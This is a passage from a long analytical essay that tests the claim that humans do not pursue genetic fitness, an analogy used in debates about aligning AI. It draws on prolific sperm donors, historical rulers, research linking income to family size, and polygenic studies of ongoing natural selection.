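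This comes much closer to meeting the sperm-bank test. He sought out new clinics after others had stopped using him, and he kept going without any prospect of raising the children. His behaviour fits a strong desire for offspring, but it also fits other motives. He has said that he wanted to help people, and a person can also become attached to being wanted or to having a record number of descendants.

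The evidence for other prolific donors is mostly weaker. *The Morality of Sperm Donation* lists a private donor who estimated his total at about 136 children in 2015 and an Englishman who claimed 800 in 2016. Nobody seems to have verified either number. Sibling registries give more reliable minimum figures because they count families that found one another. One American registry had more than 20 groups of at least 75 half-siblings.

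Several fertility doctors secretly used their own sperm. Fifteen children were linked to the case of an American doctor convicted in 1992, and accusers put the total as high as 75. Another admitted using his own sperm in December 2017, and by the following August home DNA tests had identified more than 36 of his children. A Dutch doctor who died in 2017 had at least 49. Bertold Wiesner, who ran a London clinic in the mid-twentieth century, may have fathered between 300 and 600 children, but those estimates extrapolate from a much smaller number of known ones.

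These doctors deceived patients who trusted them, which makes their cases look like a deliberate attempt to multiply their genes. They also had an unusual opportunity, since their own sperm was fresh, free and convenient when a patient was waiting and no donor was at hand. They were well paid, and a doctor who lived for his gene copies could have persuaded colleagues at other clinics to use him as a donor or spent his savings on surrogates. No such spending has come to light in these cases.

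### Very large families through surrogacy

Sperm banks limit how many children a donor can father, but a rich man can have many more by paying surrogates. Commercial surrogacy in the United States usually costs well over $100,000 per child, so someone with $100 million could pay for several hundred.

A few rich men have had many children through surrogates. In 2018 a Bangkok court gave Mitsutoki Shigeta, the son of a Japanese telecoms billionaire, sole custody of 13 children he had fathered through Thai surrogates. The court found that he had the means to look after them. The founder of a clinic he had used told reporters that he wanted 10 to 15 babies a year for the rest of his life, a claim the court didn't rule on. In December 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on Xu Bo, a Chinese games entrepreneur whose company said he had more than 100 children through American surrogates. According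 to the newspaper, he told a Los Angeles judge that he wanted sons to take over his business, and she refused him parental rights over the children in that case.

Pavel Durov, who founded the messaging service Telegram, wrote in 2024 that he had more than 100 biological children in 12 countries through sperm donation. He said he first donated for a friend and continued because a clinic told him good donors were scarce. A Moscow clinic has since advertised free IVF, paid for by Durov, for women who use his sperm. Yudkowsky and Soares say we would see men paying for strangers to have their children if people wanted copies of their genes, although Durov presents what he does as a public service.

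Xu's reported preference for sons is hard to reconcile with a concern for spreading his genes, because a daughter carries as many of her father's genes as a son does. A man who wants an heir to run his firm wants a particular kind of descendant, and passing on his genes is a by-product.

### Rulers with hundreds of children

Before artificial insemination, only men with sexual access to many women, such as a few rulers, could have hundreds of children. The best-known case is Moulay Ismael, emperor of Morocco from 1672 to 1727, whom the *Guinness Book of Records* credits with 888 children. Sceptics argued that this was biologically impossible. *The Case of Moulay Ismael* (Oberzaucher and Grammer, 2014) tested the claim with a computer simulation.

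The simulation was based on a report by Dominique Busnot, a French diplomat, who wrote in 1704 that the emperor had 600 sons by four wives and 500 concubines. Counting daughters, that would be about 1,171 children in 32 years, or one every ten days. The simulation gave each woman a menstrual cycle with a chance of conception for each day, and removed her from the pool for 18 months once she was pregnant. It also allowed for miscarriage, infant deaths and the ageing of the emperor's sperm.

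The answer depended on the conception data used. Two models based on ordinary couples required about 1.4 and 1.6 copulations a day. A third required only 0.83, but it relied on data from soldiers' wives and pregnancies from rape, and on the disputed idea that rare or stressful sex can trigger ovulation. Busnot's count was therefore achievable with effort, but this doesn't show that it was accurate.

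Oberzaucher and Grammer also found that adding women to the harem stopped increasing the emperor's number of children once it reached somewhere between 65 and 110 women, because he himself was then the limit. They suggest that he may have kept the rest to deprive rival men of them, which could in principle raise his relative fitness. But a few hundred women were too few to make much difference in a whole country, and it seems at least as likely that he kept them for display.

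Busnot also wrote that midwives suffocated the concubines' daughters at birth. If he was right, the emperor had several hundred of his own children killed, nearly half of the total. A mother whose infant died would have become fertile again sooner, but he gained nothing from that because he already had four or five times as many women as he could use.

Fath-Ali Shah, who ruled Persia in the early nineteenth century, reportedly had 260 children, of whom 101 were alive when he died. *The offspring sex ratio at birth* notes that historians don't explain how they got this count. Oberzaucher and Grammer cite a genetic study that traced the male line of about 8 per cent of Asian men to Genghis Khan's family. Nobody has tested his remains, so the link to him is an inference, and the male line accounts for only a small part of anyone's DNA.

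Yudkowsky and Soares reply that most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. That standard is unfair, because by Oberzaucher and Grammer's figures even 2,000 would have taken roughly one and a half to three copulations a day for 32 years. Hundreds were possible, though, and most rulers had far fewer. Some faced real obstacles, such as a church that recognised only one wife or the likelihood that too many sons would cause a war of succession. But a ruler who cared more about his genes than about his dynasty's stability would have accepted the war.

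### Are some humans fitness maximisers?

Some participants in the AI debate have argued that a minority of people do optimise for genetic fitness. They point to people who choose partners for their health and parental qualities and turn down careers that would interfere with a large family. On this view, these people are fitness maximisers with limited abilities, just as a mediocre chess program is still optimising to win.

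The comparison with chess separates motive from skill. A man of ordinary intelligence who cared only about reproduction but had never heard of sperm banks would change his plans as soon as he learned of them. Someone who wants a big family and doesn't change their plans after hearing about sperm banks has a different goal, probably to raise children. By this standard, a devoted mother of eight isn't a fitness maximiser, however many descendants she leaves.

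Some women describe becoming pregnant as a change in identity, after which they feel part of a chain of generations. If a woman had valued her genes all along, she would already have cared about her first cousins a quarter as much as she came to care about her child, because a cousin shares an eighth of her genes by recent descent and a child shares half. A sudden change on becoming a mother looks more like a drive that pregnancy switches on.

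Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a handful of people may care deeply about propagating their genes. They suspect that some others who seem to care are competing to win, and would compete just as hard over children without DNA if everyone else had them. The suspicion is fair for a billionaire who publicly counts his offspring, but nobody can test it yet, and it would be a mistake to dismiss every apparent case this way. The Dutch donor pursued offspring for years at some personal sacrifice. If he wanted them for their own sake, then a human mind can have something close to a desire to propagate one's genes, which most people lack.

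One such man would show only that the motive is possible. Reporters and courts notice prolific fathers because they have so many children, so we can learn little about everyone else from a list of them. Others may have gone unnoticed, but even a thousand men like the Dutch donor would be about one in three million of the world's adult men.

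## Do wealth and status still lead to more children?

Many people want money, promotion and respect, though very few want hundreds of children. Wealth and status helped men have more children in many herding and farming societies, according to *Natural Selection on Male Wealth in Humans* (Nettle and Pollet, 2008). A rich man could marry sooner, support more than one wife and feed a larger family. Status is therefore a proxy for reproductive success, and a good one to test because people still spend decades pursuing it although conditions have changed. Rich countries allow only one spouse at a time, contraception separates sex from births, and nearly all the children of poor parents survive. Vining thought that in such countries successful people had fewer children than everyone else.

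### Status and sex in Quebec

The anthropologist Daniel Pérusse thought Vining was measuring the wrong thing. Because selection had worked largely through the desire for sex, he asked in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* (Pérusse, 1993) whether status still brings men more sex.

He estimated how many pregnancies each man would have caused without contraception, and called this the number of potential conceptions. Kanazawa (2003), in *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?*, gives the formula. For each partner, one calculates

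1 − (1 − p)^P

and then adds up the results for all partners. Here p is the chance that a single act of intercourse leads to conception, and P is the number of times the man had sex with that partner in the period. The expression is the chance of at least one conception with her. If p is 3 per cent, for example, a man who has sex 100 times with one woman scores 0.95, while a man who has sex ten times with each of ten women scores 2.6. Extra partners matter more than extra sex because a pregnant woman can't conceive again.

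Among Pérusse's men, status had no correlation with number of children after allowing for age. Its correlation with potential conceptions was 0.16 overall and 0.63 among unmarried men in their thirties. Pérusse's abstract reports that status explained as much as 62 per cent of the variation in potential fertility, but a correlation of 0.16 corresponds to less than 3 per cent, so the larger figure can't describe the whole sample. Some of his subgroups had only 8 or 14 men. His claim that the sample was representative is hard to accept, because all 433 participants were white French speakers whom students at two Quebec universities found among their acquaintances.

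Kanazawa repeated the test with a national survey of American adults. Among 3,181 men, those with higher incomes reported more partners since the age of eighteen and more frequent sex in the past year, after he adjusted for age, race, religion and marital status. Unmarried women's income made no difference to their number of partners. The effect for men was small. Among unmarried men, an income one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) higher went with 0.09 of a standard deviation more partners over five years.

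Kanazawa concludes that richer men would still have more children if contraception didn't exist. This conclusion is too strong, because contraception is one reason people agree to casual sex, and many of the encounters in his data probably wouldn't have happened without it. The studies do support the smaller claim that women still prefer men with money and status to some extent, as the evolutionary account predicts.

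Kanazawa also found that richer men were much more likely to marry. This may matter more, since marriage usually leads to children even when couples use contraception. The finding casts doubt on his evidence that income no longer leads to more children. He reports a correlation of −0.02 between income and number of children among about 12,000 American men, but only after adjusting for whether they were currently married. If money helps men have children mainly by helping them find a wife, the adjustment removes most of the effect.

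### British men and women born in 1958

Nettle and Pollet used data from a study that has followed people born in Britain during one week of March 1958. At 46, when nearly all of them had finished having children, about 2,600 men and 3,000 women gave enough information to compare their income with their family size.

The selection gradient, which is the number of standard deviations by which family size changes when income rises by one standard deviation, was +0.10 for men and −0.18 for women. Suppose the standard deviation of family size is about 1.2 children, which is roughly normal for a rich country. A man whose income is one standard deviation above average, which puts him in about the top sixth, would then have 0.12 more children than a man on an average income, or one extra child for every eight such men. Income explained about 1 per cent of the variation in family size among men and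 3 per cent among women.

Nettle and Pollet compared this gradient for men with results from ten other societies.

| Societies | What the researchers measured | Average gradient for men |
|---|---|---|
| Two Kenyan groups, one of herders and one of farmers | Wealth | 0.63 |
| Three hunter-gatherer groups | Hunting ability | 0.30 |
| Three European or European-descended farming populations before industrialisation | Wealth | 0.24 |
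| Britain, Sweden and the United States today | Income | 0.13 |

Some of the older samples had only a few dozen men, and a hunter's skill is hard to measure because luck affects what he brings home. But the drop is large, and Nettle and Pollet have a plausible explanation. *Male income and reproductive success*, by the economist Jason Collins, summarises their explanation as the spread of monogamy and a narrower range of family sizes, with no change in how much women value a man's income. The Kenyan groups, by contrast, allowed a rich man to take several wives.

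Nettle and Pollet nevertheless call selection on male wealth "ubiquitous and substantial". They compared it with 995 selection gradients that biologists had measured in other species, and the modern human figure fell near the middle. A biologist can reasonably call that substantial, but an eighth of a child is very little to a man deciding whether to take a more demanding job.

### Why do poorer men have fewer children?

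In the British data, richer men had more children almost entirely because they were less likely to remain childless. Among men who had at least one child, income made no significant difference to how many they had. For each 2.7-fold increase in income, the odds of being childless fell by more than half, and the odds of never having married fell by about three quarters. Richer men weren't significantly more likely to marry again and start a second family.

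The pattern extends well beyond Britain. In 13 European countries, men's income had either no relationship or a slightly positive one with their number of children (Barthold, Myrskylä and Jones 2012, *Childlessness drives the sex difference*). Men on low incomes were relatively likely to be childless. Among parents, both men and women with higher incomes had fewer children. Hopcroft (2022) also gives childlessness among low-income men as the main reason for the link in the United States.

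Stephanie Hegarty's BBC article *The real reason for the rise in male childlessness* (2024) cites a Norwegian study in which 72 per cent of men in the lowest 5 per cent of earners were childless, compared with 11 per cent of the highest earners. If fathers in both groups had 2.2 children on average, this difference in childlessness alone would leave the poorest men with an average of 0.6 children and the richest with almost 2.0.

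Money doesn't cause all of this gap. The lowest-paid 5 per cent must include many men with serious illnesses or disabilities, which can make it harder to earn a living and to find a partner. Fathers may also work harder because they have children to support. Collins notes that Nettle and Pollet doubted this explanation but couldn't rule it out. Even so, women's preference for men with resources probably accounts for part of the link, because studies find that preference in many cultures.

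Poorer men don't seem to want many fewer children than richer men. Hegarty writes that low-income men are particularly likely to want children and be unable to have them. If so, income mainly affects whether men have the children they want, rather than how many they want.

### Women, education and time

Nettle and Pollet found the reverse pattern among British women. A woman's odds of being childless more than doubled with each 2.7-fold increase in her income, and women with higher incomes were more likely never to have married. Women with degrees had 0.22 fewer children than the least educated women, while the difference among men was only 0.09. The gap among women was also due to childlessness, since education made no significant difference to how many children mothers had.

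Among men, higher income is associated with having more children, but more education is associated with having fewer. A man with a degree had about twice the odds of being childless as a man with few qualifications on the same income. Many older studies ranked people by the prestige of their occupation, which mixes the two effects, and some included people who were still having children. Nettle and Pollet think these flaws explain why Vining and others found that successful men had no more children than other men, or fewer. The evidence for this pattern is stronger among women.

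A woman who studies until 25 and then builds a career has fewer years left to have children and loses more pay if she stops work. The Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank that promotes marriage and family life, also finds in *More Money, More Babies, Part 2* that higher earnings go with more children for men and fewer for women. It suggests that time is the real constraint on women.

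But the British figure for women partly reflects the effect of children on income. Nettle and Pollet measured pay at 46 and left out people who had no earnings. A woman with one child who works full time will earn more than a colleague with three children who works only mornings, but her higher pay didn't cause her to have fewer children. Comparing incomes over a whole working life reduces this problem but can't remove it.

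### Lifetime incomes in Sweden

In *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing* (2022), the demographer Martin Kolk compared people's accumulated income with the number of children they had. For people born in Sweden between 1940 and 1970, he added up yearly income from age 20, as far as age 60 where the records allowed. He used national tax registers and a register that links children to their biological parents.

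Among Swedish men born in 1940, 1950 and 1960, those with higher incomes had more children. The poorest averaged fewer than 1.5, while men with higher incomes averaged well over 2. Men with the very highest incomes averaged close to 3.5 if they were born in 1940 and 2.5 if they were born later. Unlike the British men, they kept having more children as their income rose, although few families had more than four.

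The pattern for women reversed within a generation. Among women born in 1940, those with high incomes had fewer children than those with low incomes. Among women born in 1960, those with somewhat above-average incomes had the most children, and those with the lowest incomes had the fewest. Kolk thinks subsidised childcare and generous parental leave made it easier to combine a job with a family. By age 42, women born in 1970 with two children had earned more on average than childless women, even though the mothers had typically spent more than two years away from work.

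Kolk's main measure of income included child allowances and parental leave payments, so having children raised it automatically, particularly for mothers. When he counted only earnings from work, the pattern was more mixed for women born in 1960 and 1970. Those with two children had earned the most, while childless women had earned relatively little and those with five children the least. For men, the two measures gave consistent results. Kolk warns that his data can't show whether higher income causes people to have more children, and he left out immigrants because he couldn't trace their whole working lives.

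These results are strong evidence against the idea that prosperity itself puts people off having children. But people still had far fewer children than a fitness maximiser would. The richest Swedish men in the later cohorts averaged 2.5 children, though they could have supported many more. Fewer than 1.5 per cent of Swedes in these cohorts had five or more.

### Is the link getting stronger?

Van Wijk and Billari (2024), in *Fertility Postponement, Economic Uncertainty, and the Increasing Income Prerequisites of Parenthood*, found that the link between income and having a first child became more strongly positive over two decades, mainly for women but also for men. They take this as evidence that people now need more money before they will start a family. How uncertain young adults felt about their finances had no consistent effect.

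Italy is a harder test because it offers parents less support than Sweden does and has more traditional expectations of mothers. *Positive effects of his and her income on first births* (Gil-Hernández, Vignoli and colleagues, 2026) uses tax records from Tuscany for 2003 to 2022, covering about 8 million person-years. Higher income made a first birth more likely for both sexes. Among married couples, two high earners were the most likely to have a child and two low earners the least likely. The link between income and first births became slightly stronger in the late 2010s.

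Both studies look only at first births, so their results depend partly on timing. A couple with more money may have their first child sooner and end up with no more children than anyone else. The Norwegian figures are better evidence, because the gap in childlessness between the lowest-earning and highest-earning men grew by almost 20 percentage points over thirty years. In *Income and fertility*, an article in the online population research magazine N-IUSSP, Kolk speculates that a positive link between the two will emerge in more and more countries this century.

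The link between wealth and number of children could strengthen even if rich people had no more children than before, because poorer people may be giving up on parenthood. That would raise the fitness of the rich relative to everyone else and make status a somewhat better proxy for fitness. This could happen without any change in how much people want children.

### Did selection give people a drive for status?

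Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* that the drive for status has survived modern conditions much better than the link between sex and children has. People recognise status whether it comes from money, military success or scientific citations, and they plan for decades to get it, in careers that didn't exist in the ancestral environment.

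After much criticism, Tyre called the post badly written and narrowed its claim. He agreed that selection had failed to make humans pursue inclusive genetic fitness, but he disputed the belief that it couldn't have done so. That belief assumes selection can only attach desires to things people sense directly, such as a sweet taste or a pretty face. A man usually still finds a woman attractive after learning that she is infertile, which suggests that his desire responds to her appearance. But status has no fixed appearance, and people seek it on internet forums where they never see one another. Tyre infers that selection can sometimes make people pursue an abstract goal, and adds that this doesn't show that aligning an AI is easy.

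The neuroscience and AI researcher Steven Byrnes offers a simpler mechanism. He thinks people have an inborn reward for sensing that someone else, especially a friend or an idol, feels good about them. The brain learns what produces this reward and generalizes to similar situations, including online ones. If so, selection never had to build in a concept of status. Byrnes also thinks this mechanism wouldn't work for genetic fitness, which is plausible because people can see approval in a face but not how many copies of their genes will exist in a century.

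Other readers doubted that Tyre had identified a goal that people successfully pursue. One argued that "human status" is just a name for whatever humans turn out to seek, since learning that grooming is a mark of status among some primates doesn't make anyone want to be groomed. Tyre had raised a similar worry. Another reader noted that nobody has defined status precisely enough to check whether people aim at it, whereas inclusive fitness has an exact definition, so failures to pursue it are easy to spot. The same reader observed that people also plan for years around having children. Fertility patients show the same persistence that impressed Tyre in ambitious professionals, which weakens the contrast between status and reproduction.

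Status is now a poor proxy for genetic fitness. One critic guessed that it is only weakly related to reproduction, much too weakly to justify the importance people give it. Studies of income support his guess. If the British association between men's income and number of children were entirely causal, a man who worked his way up from an average income to the top sixth would gain about 0.12 of a child. An average applicant to the Cryos sperm bank could expect about eight times as many for far less work. Among British women born in 1958, those with higher incomes had fewer children, so pursuing a higher income may have reduced their fitness.

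Income is only one kind of status, and being admired in a church or village might be more closely tied to family size. The average also hides a large difference between men. A man with no steady job may need one before anyone will marry him, so for him the drive to earn more can still lead to children. A married surgeon who gives up his weekends to become a professor gains very little fitness from it, at least in Britain, and having a third child would probably add more.

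## Is natural selection still acting on family size?

In Britain and Sweden, men with higher incomes have somewhat more children than men with lower incomes. Differences like this lead to natural selection only if the people with larger families also differ genetically from everyone else, so that the variants they carry become a little more common in the next generation. Better medicine hasn't ended natural selection. Nearly all children in rich countries now survive, so selection there works mostly through how many children people have.

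### Measuring selection in living people

Researchers begin with lifetime reproductive success, the number of children a person has had by an age when few people have more. They divide it by the average for people born in the same year to get relative fitness, so a woman with three children whose contemporaries averaged two has a relative fitness of 1.5. This corrects for the fall in family sizes. Jonathan Beauchamp's *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States* (2016) covers Americans born between 1931 and 1953, and the average fell from about three children to about two over those birth years. Without the correction, any trait more common among the older people would seem to lead to large families.

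A trait is under selection if it rises and falls with relative fitness, a relationship measured by their covariance. Under the Robertson–Price identity, the average genetic value of a trait changes from one generation to the next by its covariance with relative fitness, mutations aside. Hugh-Jones and Edwards (2024) give this rule in *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans*.

Suppose half of a population has a genetic score of +1 on some trait and averages 1.9 children, while the other half scores −1 and averages 2.1. The average score is 0, and the two halves have relative fitnesses of 0.95 and 1.05. A child's score is on average midway between its parents' scores, so the average in the next generation is

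½ × (+1 × 0.95) + ½ × (−1 × 1.05) = −0.05.

A difference of a fifth of a child between the two halves has moved the average by a twentieth of a standard deviation, which is also the covariance.

Often researchers can measure a trait but not the genes behind it. They then use the breeder's equation, which animal breeders developed to predict the results of choosing which animals to mate:

R = h²S

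S is the trait's average among parents, counting each parent once per child, minus its average in the whole population. Heritability, h², is the share of a trait's variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences. R is the resulting change in the next generation's average.

*The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* applies the equation to a population of red deer. Females that gave birth earlier in the year had more young over their lifetimes, so S was −1.37 days, and the heritability of birth date was 0.17. Multiplying the two gives a predicted change of −0.23 days per generation. The published prediction is −0.25, and the gap probably comes from rounding and how the researchers handled uncertainty. Over 45 years, births would move about a day and a half earlier.

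The same calculation works for human education. In Sanjak, Sidorenko and colleagues (2018), *Evidence of directional and stabilizing selection in contemporary humans*, the data come from UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million British volunteers. One standard deviation more education went with a relative fitness 0.061 lower among women and 0.009 lower among men. These numbers are already S in standard deviations, and they average −0.035. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, cite estimates of heritability as high as 40 per cent. That gives

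R = 0.40 × (−0.035) = −0.014

of a standard deviation per generation. If a standard deviation is about 3.5 years of education, as in Iceland, selection would reduce the average by about two and a half weeks per generation.

The breeder's equation can be badly wrong because it assumes that the genes behind a trait have the same relationship to family size as the trait itself. Taller British men had slightly more children, but Sanjak and colleagues found almost no genetic correlation between men's height and their relative fitness, so they don't expect men to become taller. For education, the equation probably underestimates the change. Beauchamp used DNA to estimate a change of about 1.5 months of education per generation, which is more than twice the British estimate but for a different country.

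### What the genetic studies found

Early work relied on family relationships. Byars, Ewbank and colleagues (2009), in *Natural Selection in a Contemporary Human Population*, used the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed families from a Massachusetts town for decades. They concluded that selection was tending to make women's reproductive lives start earlier and end later, and they expected later generations of women to be shorter. According to *The Biodemography of Fertility*, genes associated with having more children in this population were also associated with an earlier first birth, shorter stature, and lower cholesterol and blood pressure.

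Newer studies use polygenic scores, which sum the estimated effects of many genetic variants on a trait. Researchers estimate how each variant relates to a trait such as years of education in one large group of people. They then calculate a score for each person in another group and check whether people with higher scores have more or fewer children. The scores are crude. The education score Kong and colleagues used explained 3.74 per cent of the variation in schooling among Icelanders, although no single variant explained more than 0.10 per cent.

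Beauchamp tested genetic scores for seven traits in Americans of European ancestry. He found selection against variants associated with more education, and weaker evidence of selection for a later first menstruation. Iceland's genealogical records, which cover nearly everyone born since 1910, allowed a larger test. Among 109,120 Icelanders born up to 1975, an education score one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.084 fewer children for women and 0.054 fewer for men.

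The women in this sample averaged 2.84 children, and each parent passes on half of their genes, so the women's share of the change per generation is

(−0.084 ÷ 2) ÷ 2.84 = −0.015

of a standard deviation. The men's share, worked out in the same way, is −0.010. People with high scores also had their children later, which slows the arrival of their genes in later generations. After allowing for this, Kong and colleagues predicted a fall of 0.0104 of a standard deviation per decade. They could check the prediction by comparing the scores of Icelanders born in different years. Among those born since 1940, the average had fallen by 0.0122 per decade, which is within the margin of error.

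The score captures only part of the genetic influence on education. Kong and colleagues estimated that if the unmeasured variants behave like the measured ones, the full genetic influence could be declining by about 0.028 of a standard deviation per decade, which might lower average IQ by 0.30 points per decade. But IQ scores rose by about 3 points per decade between 1932 and 1978, for reasons that most researchers consider environmental. A polygenic score can fall while the trait itself rises rapidly, and Courtiol, Tropf and Mills (2016) warn against misinterpreting results of this kind in *When genes and environment disagree*, a commentary on Beauchamp's study.

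Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui's *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (2022) compared 33 polygenic scores with family size for about 349,000 people in UK Biobank. Twenty-three scores were clearly related to number of children. Scores that predicted higher earnings, more education and better health went with fewer children, and the pattern was similar among the participants' parents. The individual effects are small. For example, among people who left school before 16, an increase of one standard deviation in the score for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) went with about 0.05 more children, according to Hugh-Jones's summary, *The natural selection paper, part 1*.

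Hugh-Jones and Edwards then found the same general pattern across three generations in the United States, using the numbers of siblings, children and grandchildren of 8,827 white participants. They also cite a study of Swedish twins in which the same genes were associated with having more children and more grandchildren. This agrees with the Uppsala records, in which having a small family didn't lead to more descendants in later generations.

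*Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection* (2023) used data on 785,604 people of European ancestry and found 43 regions of the genome associated with number of children or with childlessness. Many of them are related to puberty, sex hormones, endometriosis or menopause. Selection still appears to be acting on the FADS genes, which help the body make certain fatty acids. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* (2023) reports that selection has acted on these genes in the same direction since the Neolithic, though its strength has varied.

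### Why do genes for education go with smaller families?

People with high education scores have fewer children only partly because they spend longer in education. Among Icelandic women with ten years of education, each additional standard deviation of the score went with 0.079 fewer children. Among men, once Kong and colleagues allowed for the score, more education went with very slightly more children, while a higher score still went with fewer.

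The age at which people start having children matters more. In Iceland, the relationship between the score and number of children disappears if one excludes births to women aged 21 or younger and men aged 22 or younger. Those births accounted for 18 per cent of the women's children and 13 per cent of the men's. Women with high scores had fewer children in their twenties and more after 30. The later births made up for those they had postponed between 22 and 30, but not for having fewer children at 21 or younger.

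Kong and colleagues suggest that the score partly reflects a tendency to plan ahead and wait for rewards. *Genetic and Phenotypic Associations of the Polygenic Score of Delay Discounting* (Fieder and Huber, 2026) offers some support. Among 5,693 people in Wisconsin, those with a higher genetic score for impatience tended to have lower genetic scores for education and for age at first birth. This overlap doesn't show that impatience caused early births. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui tested a related idea by adjusting for people's attitude to risk, which made almost no difference to their results. But they measured that attitude with a single yes-or-no question, and taking risks isn't the same as being impatient.

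Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui prefer an economic explanation. Suppose a person earns a wage W and each child takes up a share b of their working time. With N children, their income is Y = (1 − bN)W. They choose N to get the highest value of

U = u(Y) + aN,

where u(Y) is the value they place on income and a is the strength of their wish for children. A higher wage raises the pay they lose by having a child, which discourages them from having one. It also makes the lost pay easier to bear, which has the opposite effect. If the first effect is stronger among people on low incomes, and the two roughly balance among people on high incomes, then genes that raise earning power will go with smaller families mainly among the poor. The relationship should also be stronger among single parents, because a child takes up more of their time.

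The British data fit the theory well. The effects of the scores were typically several times larger in the poorest households than in the richest, and larger among people living without a partner. The American data fit less well. The effects were also larger among poorer and unmarried people, but Hugh-Jones and Edwards found no clear difference by education or age at first birth. Their sample was much smaller than the British one, so they could have missed a difference.

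### How heritable is family size?

Sanjak and colleagues estimated that common genetic variants account for 5.6 per cent of the variation in relative fitness among British women and 3.3 per cent among men. These are minimum figures because the method leaves out rare variants, which also contribute. Twin studies usually give higher estimates.

Biologists expect a trait so closely tied to fitness to have low heritability, since selection has had a long time to remove variants that reduce fitness. But the heritability of family size can rise when conditions change. A woman in 1750 who had little desire for children probably had about as many as her neighbours, because she married and had no reliable way to avoid pregnancy. With the pill, a woman who felt the same way could remain childless. If genes influenced how much women wanted children, those genes would then begin to affect family size.

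The history of fertility decline gives some support to this idea. Kohler, Rodgers and Christensen (1999) compared identical and fraternal Danish twins and found that the genetic influence on family size differed between sexes and generations, and grew among women as Danish birth rates fell. Tropf and colleagues (2017) studied seven populations and found that genes explained much less of the variation in number of children in the pooled populations than within each one. They found no such drop for height. The most likely reason is that different genes affect family size in different places and periods.

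### How long would a noticeable change take?

The breeder's equation gives a rough answer when the trait is family size itself. Suppose couples have two children on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Large families contribute more children to the next generation than small ones, so the average child grows up in a family larger than the average couple's. The difference is S, and it equals the variance divided by the average:

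S = 1.2² ÷ 2 = 0.72.

The average child therefore comes from a family of 2.72 children. Multiplying 0.72 by the heritability gives the expected gain per generation. The table shows how long selection would take to add half a child, about the gap between the American fertility rate and replacement level. The lowest heritability in the table is the average of the figures for British women and men, and the others are illustrative.

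| Heritability of family size | Gain per generation | Time to add half a child |
|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | 0.03 children | 16 generations (about 450 years) |
| 0.1 | 0.07 children | 7 generations (about 200 years) |
| 0.2 | 0.14 children | 3 or 4 generations (about 100 years) |
| 0.4 | 0.29 children | 2 generations (about 50 years) |

The fastest scenario for a genetic rise in family size looks unlikely for recent British generations. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui found a correlation of only 0.1 between people's relative fitness and their parents'. If genes caused all of this resemblance, heritability would be roughly 0.1 to 0.2, but upbringing must account for some of it. A noticeable rise in family size through genes alone would therefore probably take one to five centuries. The results of population models of a fertility recovery depend heavily on the heritability used.

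Even these estimates may overstate the pace of change, because they assume that the same genes affect family size throughout. The pooled results from seven populations suggest that they don't. Change can be quicker in a stable society. In a historical Canadian population with high fertility, women's age at first birth fell by about three years over 140 years, or only about five generations, and the researchers attributed the fall to selection. Customs there changed much less over that time than they have in rich countries since 1960.

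The genetic average for education would also fall slowly. At the faster Icelandic rate of 0.028 of a standard deviation per decade, it would take about 360 years to fall by one standard deviation. For cognitive performance, Hugh-Jones and Edwards estimate a fall equivalent to about 0.6 IQ points per generation in the United States, though they call this estimate a guess.

### How reliable are the estimates?

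UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier and better educated than the British public, and the relationship between the scores and family size is weakest among educated people. When Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui weighted the sample to match the population, the effects grew by 48 per cent on average. Most earlier estimates from volunteers are therefore probably too low.

Deaths can also bias the results. More than half of the Icelanders in one group born before 1940 had died by 2016, and those with high education scores were more likely to have survived. The oldest people sampled therefore had unusually high scores, which made the decline between generations look too steep, so Kong and colleagues relied on people born since 1940 for their check.

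Population structure, meaning genetic differences between groups with different ancestry, is another problem. If families in one region were larger because of local customs, and a variant with no effect happened to be common there, the variant would be associated with large families. It would become more common in the country as a whole, but this would not show that selection favoured whatever trait researchers had linked it to. Researchers reduce the problem by adjusting for broad patterns of ancestry, although the adjustment is probably imperfect.

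Almost all of this evidence comes from people of European ancestry, and *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* notes that little is known about selection in African and Asian populations. Selection can also change direction over time. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* (2025) describes about 15,000 English men's wills from the sixteenth to twentieth centuries, in which the wealthiest men had nearly twice as many surviving children as the poorest. After industrialisation, people with higher incomes generally came to have smaller families. This has since reversed in some groups, including Swedish men and more recent generations of Swedish women, so selection against genes that raise earnings may already be weakening in those groups.

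Selection can differ between groups even within one country and period. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (2025) found that selection on when people have children depended on their education and sex, and that actual trends in timing went in the opposite direction to selection. *Distinct genetic architecture in the tails of complex traits* (2026) calls present-day family size a limited guide to past selection because social structure can influence how many children people have. Having few children can also cause a trait, as it probably did for some of the British women born in 1958 who had high pay at 46. Using DNA avoids this problem because having children doesn't change the variants a person was born with.

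### Does selection show that people pursue fitness?

Selection on family size shows that people differ in how many children they have, partly for genetic reasons. It is very weak evidence about whether they are trying to have as many as possible. For example, if everyone cared only about reproduction, lived in the same circumstances and had ten children, there would be no selection on family size.

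The economic model makes the connection clearer. If u(Y) is the logarithm of income, the two effects of a higher wage cancel out exactly, and a person's best number of children is

N = 1/b − 1/a.

Suppose each child takes up an eighth of a person's time, so that b is 1/8, and let a measure how strongly the person wants children. The person then has 1/b − 1/a children. Someone who cared only about children would have a very large a and eight children. Two people with a of 1/5 and 1/6 would have three and two children. If the difference between them were genetic, selection would favour the first, but only because both had far fewer than eight. Selection on the wish for children is therefore strongest when many people fall short of the maximum by different amounts.

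The genetic studies show little sign that selection on education works through the wish for children. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui rejected the idea that their genetic scores reflect this wish as an explanation for the pattern they found. In their model, a stronger wish for children makes more difference to family size among people with greater earning power, but the scores made less difference among educated and well-off people.

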